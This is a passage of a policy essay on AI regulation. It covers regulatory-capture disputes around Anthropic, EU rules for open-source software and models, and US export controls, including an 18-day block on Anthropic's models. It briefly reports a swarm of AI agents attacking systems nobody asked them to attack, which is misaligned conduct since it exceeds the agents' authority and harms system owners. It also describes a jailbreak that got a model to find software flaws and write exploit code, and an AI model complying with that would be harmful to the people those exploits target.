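The dispute resumed on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard from trusted people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's evidence was hearsay, and Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

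Amodei replied on X in August with his fullest defence up to that point. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power. In the text archived by the newsletter The Code, he compared them to courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice.

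Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in long lines for approval while China adopted no such constraint. Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers face plenty of safety rules and still compete. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although big chains probably find compliance easier. Kahn's reply is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation creates monopolies, but it is weak evidence about an industry with perhaps half a dozen leading firms.

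Amodei's argument about exemptions is mostly right, since a startup exempt from a rule can't be crushed by the cost of complying with it. But the exemption has two gaps. The first affects companies just above the threshold, for which compliance takes the largest share of revenue. Kahn's newsletter put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion, so a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold would spend 130 times as large a share of its revenue on the same compliance work. Such a company has more to fear from Anthropic's proposals than a startup does.

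The second gap is the one open-source developers found in SB 1047. An exemption doesn't help a startup if the rule stops a larger developer from releasing the open-weight model the startup builds on. For that startup, the important promise in Amodei's post was instead that the rules should "leave room for open-weights models".

The revenue threshold has spread anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a draft federal bill that covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to publish safety reports, report accidents to a federal centre, and submit to audits by organisations the centre licenses.

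Amodei's critics had money at stake too. Baker is an investor, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and mandatory testing could slow Nvidia's and Meta's businesses. Having a financial interest doesn't make either side wrong, but only the critics had a catchy name for the other side's conflict of interest. "Regulatory capture" in the popular sense means asking for too much regulation, and there is no equally handy phrase for a company that profits because a rule never passed.

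### Pacing the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now helping to build its successors fast enough to outrun safety work. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
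2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He acknowledged that his advocacy had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. This time, however, the heads of the competing companies publicly agreed with him the same day, including Altman and Musk, who had endorsed Sacks's attack eleven months earlier.

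The sharpest criticism came from Karpf (2026), who wanted tougher regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote, but objected that every proposal benefited Anthropic. The company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and Amodei wanted the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already did. Economists would call this raising rivals' costs.

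Karpf doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work beside its employees for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply to join them, and one who earns as much will probably be paid by people invested in Anthropic. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf pointed out that they work inside banks only because the government requires it. Amodei did ask governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's step, which answers part of the objection but doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators.

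Karpf and Sacks made almost the same accusation but drew opposite conclusions. Sacks wanted no new agency, while Karpf wanted the government to write and enforce the rules itself. Amodei has at least agreed that AI's leaders, himself included, should not set its guardrails (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

A speed limit would bind the leading companies and leave those behind free to catch up, which supports Amodei's claim that he favours smaller competitors. But it would also help the leaders by saving them a great deal of money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Slowing down together would also let the leaders keep customers that any one of them would risk losing by slowing down alone.

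### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers took that last point to a federal court in California on September 18, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They sued on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders publicly endorsed it, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

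Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting to shut competitors out, whereas the subscribers accuse the four companies of ceasing to compete with each other, at their customers' expense. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

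They had little choice about the second exception. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws against their trucking competitors, because antitrust law doesn't forbid companies from asking the government for things. (Stigler studied the same two industries.) Lobbying for a rule that keeps newcomers out is therefore generally legal, while a private agreement to slow down may not be, even if the lobbying does more damage to competition.

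The subscribers will probably have difficulty proving the agreement. Three executives praising a competitor's essay does not amount to a contract. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support, and asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their talks. Such a public request would be unusual from people who had already secretly fixed a market. The subscribers argue that the public exchange was itself the coordination.

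In November, Amodei (2026) set out five elements of a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He noted that a White House accord had already recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Thirteen months earlier, a White House adviser had called his company's safety warnings fear-mongering. Suspicion continued after the White House changed its position. Later in November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their lead.

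### Is capture happening?

Researchers who have looked for capture in AI policy have mostly worried about the opposite of what Sacks alleged. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Most also thought American policy did not yet amount to capture, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

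Only three of the interviews touched on companies using rules against their competitors. A think-tank executive said AI companies weren't trying to do this because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds. An economist said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still true for a startup that wants to train a frontier model, but not for one that wants to download a model for free. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to meet the same standard. Karpf made much the same complaint about Anthropic two and a half years later.

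AIAL looked more broadly, checking 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to organising small businesses to oppose a policy. Its researchers took 25 articles from a collection they had assembled on the subject and 75 from Reuters coverage around AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. They found at least one mechanism in 89 articles. Two people read each article independently. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The categories therefore leave plenty of room for judgement, and the researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

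The argument AIAL most often found in defence of capture was that regulation stifles innovation. Sacks has used the same argument against Anthropic. AIAL would count this as evidence against him, but regulation sometimes does stifle innovation, and a person can say so without having been captured.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf comes closer to Sacks. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, his *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to powerful incumbents who use the rules for economic or political advantage. Dickinson lists the reasons: the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These reasons to expect capture would apply equally to lobbyists trying to weaken a rule and to those trying to toughen it.

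None of this would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which starts from what the public interest requires. Wei's interviewees didn't agree on that, and named 14 different goals for AI regulation. There was also little policy to examine, since Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. Sacks's charge is therefore mainly a prediction about laws that don't exist yet. The evidence so far makes it plausible that Anthropic would gain from some of the rules it wants, but nobody has shown that it wants them for that reason.

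### What the public believes

Even so, suspicion is widespread. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 American adults in June 2026, before the disputes over open weights and pacing. Asked about the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry, 43 percent said they were designed mainly to benefit the companies, an answer that mentioned shaping regulations in favour of established firms. Only 9 percent said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 15 percent thought the motives were equally mixed and 33 percent weren't sure.

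The same people overwhelmingly wanted safety rules, whichever party they supported, as Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows.

| Proposed rule | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish the results of safety tests | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Outside experts must review the most powerful systems | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| The government may block a system that poses a risk | 81% | 83% | 80% |

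These are close to the rules that Amodei has asked for. Since 89 percent of adults support outside review and 43 percent think the industry's proposals are self-serving, at least 32 percent must hold both views. These people evidently don't reject a rule just because a company has a selfish motive for proposing it. So the charge may damage trust in Anthropic more than it reduces support for regulation, though Sacks wanted it to do both.

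### How the belief could have spread

Few people have time to read a bill, so many judge it by who supports and opposes it. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a statement by a politician, expert or executive that others rely on to form their own view. A company's position can also be a cue. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing ballot measures on insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia polled voters as they left the polls for *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). He found that those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much as well-informed voters did, because they took the industry's support as a warning. An AI company that endorses a safety rule may likewise make people suspicious of the rule, whether or not the suspicion is deserved.

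*Legitimacy Politics* (2023), by Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, reports survey experiments in which people read statements praising or criticising international organisations. Statements from governments and campaign groups changed opinions more than statements from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. AI companies aren't international organisations, but if the same pattern holds for them, Sacks had two advantages over Amodei in October 2025, because he spoke for a government and was attacking, while Amodei was defending his own company.

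In a small test of its own, Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, and told a random part of the sample that its author was Senator Bernie Sanders. Support fell from 69 percent to 64 percent when he was named, roughly what chance alone could produce with samples of that size. Among Republicans it fell from 59 percent to 48 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Naming a disliked politician can evidently reduce support for a proposal without making it unpopular. Naming a disliked company may well do the same, though Verasight didn't test that.

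Partisan cues can't be the whole explanation. Even after the Trump administration attacked Anthropic, more Democrats trusted the government than trusted the company to judge whether a model was safe. Republicans did too, by 38 percent to 9. More than half of all adults said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion. Many people who distrust the industry's proposals have probably never heard of Sacks and simply assume that companies ask for what benefits them.

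The dated posts and letters show who repeated the charge and in what order. It passed from investors and open-source executives to the vice president and Sacks, then to commentators and think tanks. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, for example, found it ironic that American AI firms were leading the calls for heavier regulation. The posts and letters don't show whether they changed any reader's mind. Finding out would require asking the same poll question before and after a prominent accusation, but Verasight's figures come from a single month.

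## Open-source developers and two European laws

The open-source developers who objected to SB 1047 never had to comply with it, because Newsom vetoed it. Open-source developers in Europe also objected to two laws, but the European Union adopted both in 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software, and the AI Act sets rules for AI models, among other things. Both laws cover some open-source work, meaning code or models that anyone may use, change and pass on. Both are less strict with it than with commercial work, although the Cyber Resilience Act was made so only after developers fought for it.

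### What the 2022 draft asked of volunteers

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022. It covers "products with digital elements", which means nearly anything with software in it, from baby monitors to operating systems. Under the draft, a manufacturer had to assess its product's security risks, document them, and supply security updates for up to five years. If attackers were exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer had 24 hours to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines could reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

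The draft exempted open-source software supplied outside "a commercial activity", but it defined commercial activity so broadly that charging for technical support could count. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of code that other programmers build into their own, and who earns €2,000 a year helping a bank install it, could have become a manufacturer under the draft, with the same kind of paperwork as Siemens.

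The nonprofit foundations behind the larger projects had a similar worry. They own a project's name and run its servers, usually with a small staff and corporate sponsorship. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, feared liability for every product containing Python, though it earned nothing from them. The Japanese site Publickey quoted the foundation's request to exempt hobbyists and other "under-resourced entities" that share code through free public repositories.

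In April 2023 a group of foundations and trade associations, including Linux Foundation Europe, complained in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that the law's drafters had hardly heard from them, although open-source code makes up more than 70 percent of the software in digital products in Europe. The French campaign group April predicted in its *Cyber Resilience Act* that the law would hold back European industry while the rest of the world went on using free software.

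A second letter that September came closer to alleging incumbent protection. The Eclipse Foundation (2023) warned that the draft would leave small European firms with fewer open-source projects and give large corporations more control over the rest. The reasoning is sound, since a project that can't afford the compliance work has to close or find a company that can pay for it. But the signatories called this an unintended consequence, so they weren't alleging capture. Their position was also a little awkward, because large technology companies provide much of the foundations' funding.

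### What the final text changed

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text of the Cyber Resilience Act on November 30, 2023. ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* described the agreement as a reprieve for open-source developers. Mike Milinkovich, who runs the Eclipse Foundation, had told the German technology site heise that the Commission never met an official delegation from the foundations. But in heise's *Open Source* he also described many formal and informal discussions, and these seem to have worked.

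The European Union's act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), now covers free software only if its maker monetises it. It also creates a legal category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but do not sell it.

| Who | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer contributing code to someone else's project | None | None |
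| The maker of free software that earns nothing from it | None | None |
| A steward | Write a security policy, cooperate with authorities, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | None |
| A company selling a product, open-source or not | All the manufacturer's duties | Up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover |

The European Commission calls the regime for stewards "light-touch", but it is mandatory. An authority that finds a steward failing to meet its obligations can order it to correct the failure.

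The final act also helps open-source projects by placing new duties on businesses that profit from free software. A manufacturer that builds free code into its product must check that code's security, and if it finds and fixes a flaw, it must send the fix to the people who maintain the code. Many companies currently do neither of these things.

Some of those businesses are small. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, a Linux Foundation survey report (Lawson, 2026), found that 62 percent of small and medium-sized manufacturers relied on open-source code for more than three quarters of their products, against 35 percent of larger ones. Lawson warns that without targeted help, compliance could become a barrier to smaller firms in the EU market. The only relief these firms get from the fines is that the smallest can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. So the revision probably took the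 burden off volunteers but left large manufacturers with their advantage over small ones.

### From open letters to compliance guides

The foundations quickly changed course. In April 2024, weeks after the Parliament approved the act, seven of them, including Eclipse, Python, Apache and Rust, announced that they would write common specifications for secure software development based on their projects' existing practices. CNLL, a French association of open-source companies, had signed the April 2023 letter. It then worked with inno³ to produce *Be ready to integrate the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a 44-page guide with model declarations of conformity.

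By January 2026 the foundations' joint group was working on a voluntary security attestation scheme, which would let a project show manufacturers that it follows good practice (Eclipse Foundation, 2026). The group had also published a white paper on what stewards should do. Eclipse later released a free toolkit for small firms and open-source projects. Open-source representatives now sit on the Commission's expert group for the act.

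The obvious reason the foundations changed their position is that they got most of what they had asked for. It helped that they had asked for specific changes and said from the start that they shared the law's aim, unlike the investors who wanted no liability for AI models at all. Other possible reasons are less flattering. Protest is not much use once a law has passed, and the foundations' corporate members had to comply and wanted help. The steward category also gave the foundations an official role that they had good reason to take up. All of this happened within a few months, so the effect of the gentler terms can't be separated from the rest.

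The foundations have not had to comply with much yet, either. The first major duty, to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, began on September 11, 2026. It requires an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions the stewards' reporting duty alongside the manufacturers' and gives no separate date for it. But Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a law firm's annotated copy of the steward article, lists the article as applying from December 11, 2027, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting names only manufacturers. Stewards therefore probably have until December 2027. Their guides and toolkits are evidence of preparation, but their compliance has not yet been tested.

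### Ignorance or unwillingness

Most individual developers had no part in the letters or the working groups. In January 2025, for a report called *Unaware and Uncertain*, the Linux Foundation surveyed 685 people who work with open-source software. It repeated the survey a year later, and Lawson gives the results side by side.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not familiar, or only slightly familiar, with the act | 62% of 685 | 66% of 843 |
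| Knew something of the act, but not whether they had to comply | 42% of 384 | 41% of 404 |
| Non-commercial developers unsure whether it could apply to them | 59% of 126 | 61% of 109 |
| Non-commercial developers who would carry on as usual | 55% | 58% |
| Concerned, but would carry on for now | 25% | 22% |
| Thinking of reducing or stopping their contributions | 5% | 6% |
| Said clear information would reassure them | 75% | 59% |

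(The 55 percent is from the 2025 report. The later one gives 58 percent for both years, which would make the 2025 answers add up to 104.)

Nearly all of the 109 developers in the 2026 survey were exempt from the act because it excludes non-commercial development. Only 27 percent knew this, while 13 percent thought they were covered and the rest weren't sure. Six or seven developers were thinking of cutting back or quitting because of the act, about a tenth of the number who didn't know the rule.

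That doesn't prove that developers would comply willingly if they understood the law, because these developers have nothing to comply with. The Linux Foundation also recruited from its own subscribers, partner groups and social media, and people who had already given up open-source work would be hard to reach that way.

The fall from 75 to 59 percent in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the shift went to "it depends on the guidance", which rose from 20 to 36 percent. After a year of general explanations, more developers apparently wanted to see the official interpretation before they relaxed. The Commission published draft guidance in March 2026 and the final version on July 27. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the final version has a section on open-source software. Both versions came after the second survey, so their effect on developers is still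 unknown.

Official channels may not be the best way to reach developers. Among respondents who had heard of the act, 48 percent had learned of it from blogs, social media and online discussions and 39 percent from open-source foundations, but only 25 percent from EU bodies. Foundations that warned developers about the draft in 2023 were explaining the final law to them in 2025.

The stewards' answers are harder to interpret because so few stewards responded. In 2026, 17 of 28 had a security policy, compared with 25 of 34 the year before. Lawson concludes that stewards are on track to meet their duties, which seems generous because only two of the 28 had documentation ready for the authorities. Half said they needed money and 39 percent wanted legal help, so some may be willing to comply but unable to pay for the work.

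### What the AI Act excuses

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. A company that provides such a model must write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

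Providers of open-source models don't have to produce the technical documentation or give information to other businesses, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This makes some sense because anyone who publishes a model's parameters, architecture and instructions has already disclosed a good deal, but a downloaded model doesn't come with a list of its training data.

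A model that anyone can download doesn't always qualify as open-source. Its licence must also allow people to use, modify and redistribute it freely, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that ban commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so Llama is not open-source on the Commission's interpretation.

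The open-source exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, though the provider can argue otherwise. The provider of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it gives the model away. Applying these duties to open models is defensible on safety grounds, because publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous.

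California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the European one. SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million imply that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. The European rule also has no revenue threshold like SB 53's. A small company that publishes a large model therefore loses its open-source exemption just as it starts to compete with the leading firms. That is a fairer complaint about the AI Act than the claim that it burdens hobbyists.

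### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only providers of systemic-risk models need the safety chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show compliance in another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign.

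Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's list now has 21 companies that signed in full, plus xAI.

| Company | What it signed | Its models | Its stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Everything | Publishes many of its weights | Had asked the EU that same month to pause parts of the AI Act |
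| Google | Everything | Best models closed, smaller ones downloadable | Warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe |
| Anthropic | Everything | Closed | Supported the code |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Best models closed, some older ones downloadable | Backed the safety part and objected to the rest |
| Meta | Nothing | Llama downloadable | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act |
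| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Nothing | Many models downloadable | Announced no refusal of the kind Meta did |

xAI's complaint was specific. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes it as calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, added that the code would hold back European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. Meta was by then one of the largest companies in the world, and it was making the small firms' argument against a code that many much smaller firms had signed.

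Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, made the opposite accusation in April 2025. It complained that the big model companies had privileged access to the drafters and had got the code weakened. If true, that would be corrosive capture. There is better evidence of the companies' access than of its effect on the text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the start, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

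On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Mätzler found supervision "very cooperative" before August and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents in order, whether they signed the code or chose another way to comply. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

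Asking questions is an early step, and it won't distinguish willing providers from unwilling ones until one declines to answer or answers badly. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This is a temporary grandfather clause of the kind Yandle warned about. It covers Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of computation.

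### Does openness predict refusal?

Although Meta and the Chinese companies did not sign the EU's code of practice, other developers who publish their weights accepted its safety rules. Mistral is the most obvious example. The code was also signed in full by IBM, which publishes its main models under a standard open-source licence, and by the French companies Pleias and LINAGORA, which make openness their selling point.

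The Chinese companies are poor evidence in either direction. ByteDance, which keeps its leading models closed, isn't on the list either, so nationality explains their absence at least as well as openness does. Signing also has no deadline, so a company that hasn't signed may not care.

A better explanation may be how much business a company could lose in Europe. Mistral is French and sells to European businesses and governments, which would notice if it rejected an official safety code. Meta earns its money in Europe from advertising and gave Llama away, so refusing put little AI revenue at risk. Openness could matter indirectly, because a company that charges for access to its model needs its customers and their regulators to be comfortable with it, while one that gives away the weights has no such sales to lose. This is only a guess, since there are so few large developers and they differ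 in several ways at once.

Mistral's signature also shows that signing is a weak measure of willingness, because the company disliked the law. Its chief executive had joined dozens of European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause that same month. During the negotiations in 2023, Mistral and the French government had lobbied for lighter rules on the models themselves.

### Licences and relocations

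Developers' licences are more revealing than the statements they sign. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the image-handling models to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment, but its main dispute at the time was with data-protection authorities over training on users' posts, and the AI Act's rules for models were still a year away. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU entirely from its licence for the Hunyuan models. Both were large developers, and both stayed out of part of the European market when they could have adapted their products to its rules.

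Ordinary open-source projects can't easily do the same. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against persons or groups. A project that banned Europeans would no longer count as open source, and would lose contributors and probably its place in shared code repositories. This makes the lack of protest in the licences harder to interpret, since developers who resent the law may keep their licence and ignore the law.

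A whole organisation can also move. RISC-V International, which maintains a free design standard for computer chips, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after foreign members worried that American trade restrictions might cut off their access to the technology. No safety rule was involved. The Eclipse Foundation moved from the United States to Belgium in 2021, so it was already a European organisation when it wrote to the Commission about the Cyber Resilience Act, and it has stayed.

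## The 2026 US block on foreign access to AI models, and how other states responded

The members who wanted RISC-V International out of the United States feared American export controls, which require a licence to supply goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. They had reason to, because in January 2025 the US government announced limits on how many AI chips most of the world could buy, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners everywhere, including citizens of its closest allies, from using two American AI models. It abandoned the chip limits before companies had to comply and lifted the ban on the models after 18 days. The US government gave a security reason for each measure, and friendly governments complained about both.

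### Three tiers of countries

Companies train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that mostly come from Nvidia. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published a rule on who could buy advanced GPUs. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The United States already restricted chip sales to China, and officials wanted to stop smuggling and close other loopholes.

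| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and ten EU members | None |
| Middle | Most others, including Poland, India, Nigeria and Pakistan | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Bottom | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | The existing strict controls stayed |

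The middle tier's limits were looser than the figure of 50,000 suggests. An order of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and didn't count towards the national cap. A company with strong enough security could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), those chips didn't count towards the cap either. (The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

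The rule split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. A company could have installed unlimited GPUs in a data centre in Germany, but not in neighbouring Poland. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament objected that this undermined the EU's single market. The European Commission said that Washington should see the EU as an economic opportunity and "not a security risk".

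Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) describes the reaction in Poland, which had hoped to become a European leader in AI. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, admitted that Poland was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, but he still expected a long-term problem. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, described the rule as a message to countries in Poland's position to "forget about developing their own superintelligence".

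Sankowski exaggerated only a little. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS set the allowance for trusted companies in the middle tier one generation behind what it thought a developer needed to train the most advanced models. A hospital in Warsaw could have bought all the chips it needed, but a Polish company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have struggled. The White House publicly listed "keeping frontier training at home" among the rule's benefits, so the intention to exclude does not have to be inferred from lobbying records.

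That doesn't make the rule a case of regulatory capture. Executives of American chip and AI companies had lobbied against it, and a chip company has little to gain from a limit on its own sales. The rule benefited the American state, which wanted to keep its lead for security and economic strength and made no effort to separate the two. Keeping most countries a generation behind does reduce the risk that a hostile country will train a dangerous model, but it also keeps most countries as customers.

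On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The allies had made the same complaint, but a new administration has its own reasons to repeat complaints about the last one. Chip companies had also wanted the rule withdrawn, so the allies can't take credit for the withdrawal.

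Washington later adopted a narrower rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they couldn't import, without putting a cap on Poland.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that taking part was voluntary and that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

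A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and fix security flaws in software.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It placed a British user of Fable 5 in London under the same restriction as a Chinese military laboratory, whereas the three tiers had distinguished between them.

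Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company would obey the directive but disagreed with it.

| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Anyone | A small group of trusted partners |
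| June 12 to 26 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 to 30 | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| From July 1 | Anyone | Approved organisations |

The government eased the order in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

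### The safety reason

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that someone else had posted another claimed jailbreak on X two days before the order. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, the government worried that a determined user could get the public version to behave like the restricted one.

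Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. These included its own small, cheap Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order stopped Britons and Canadians from getting help that a Chinese company's model already offered.

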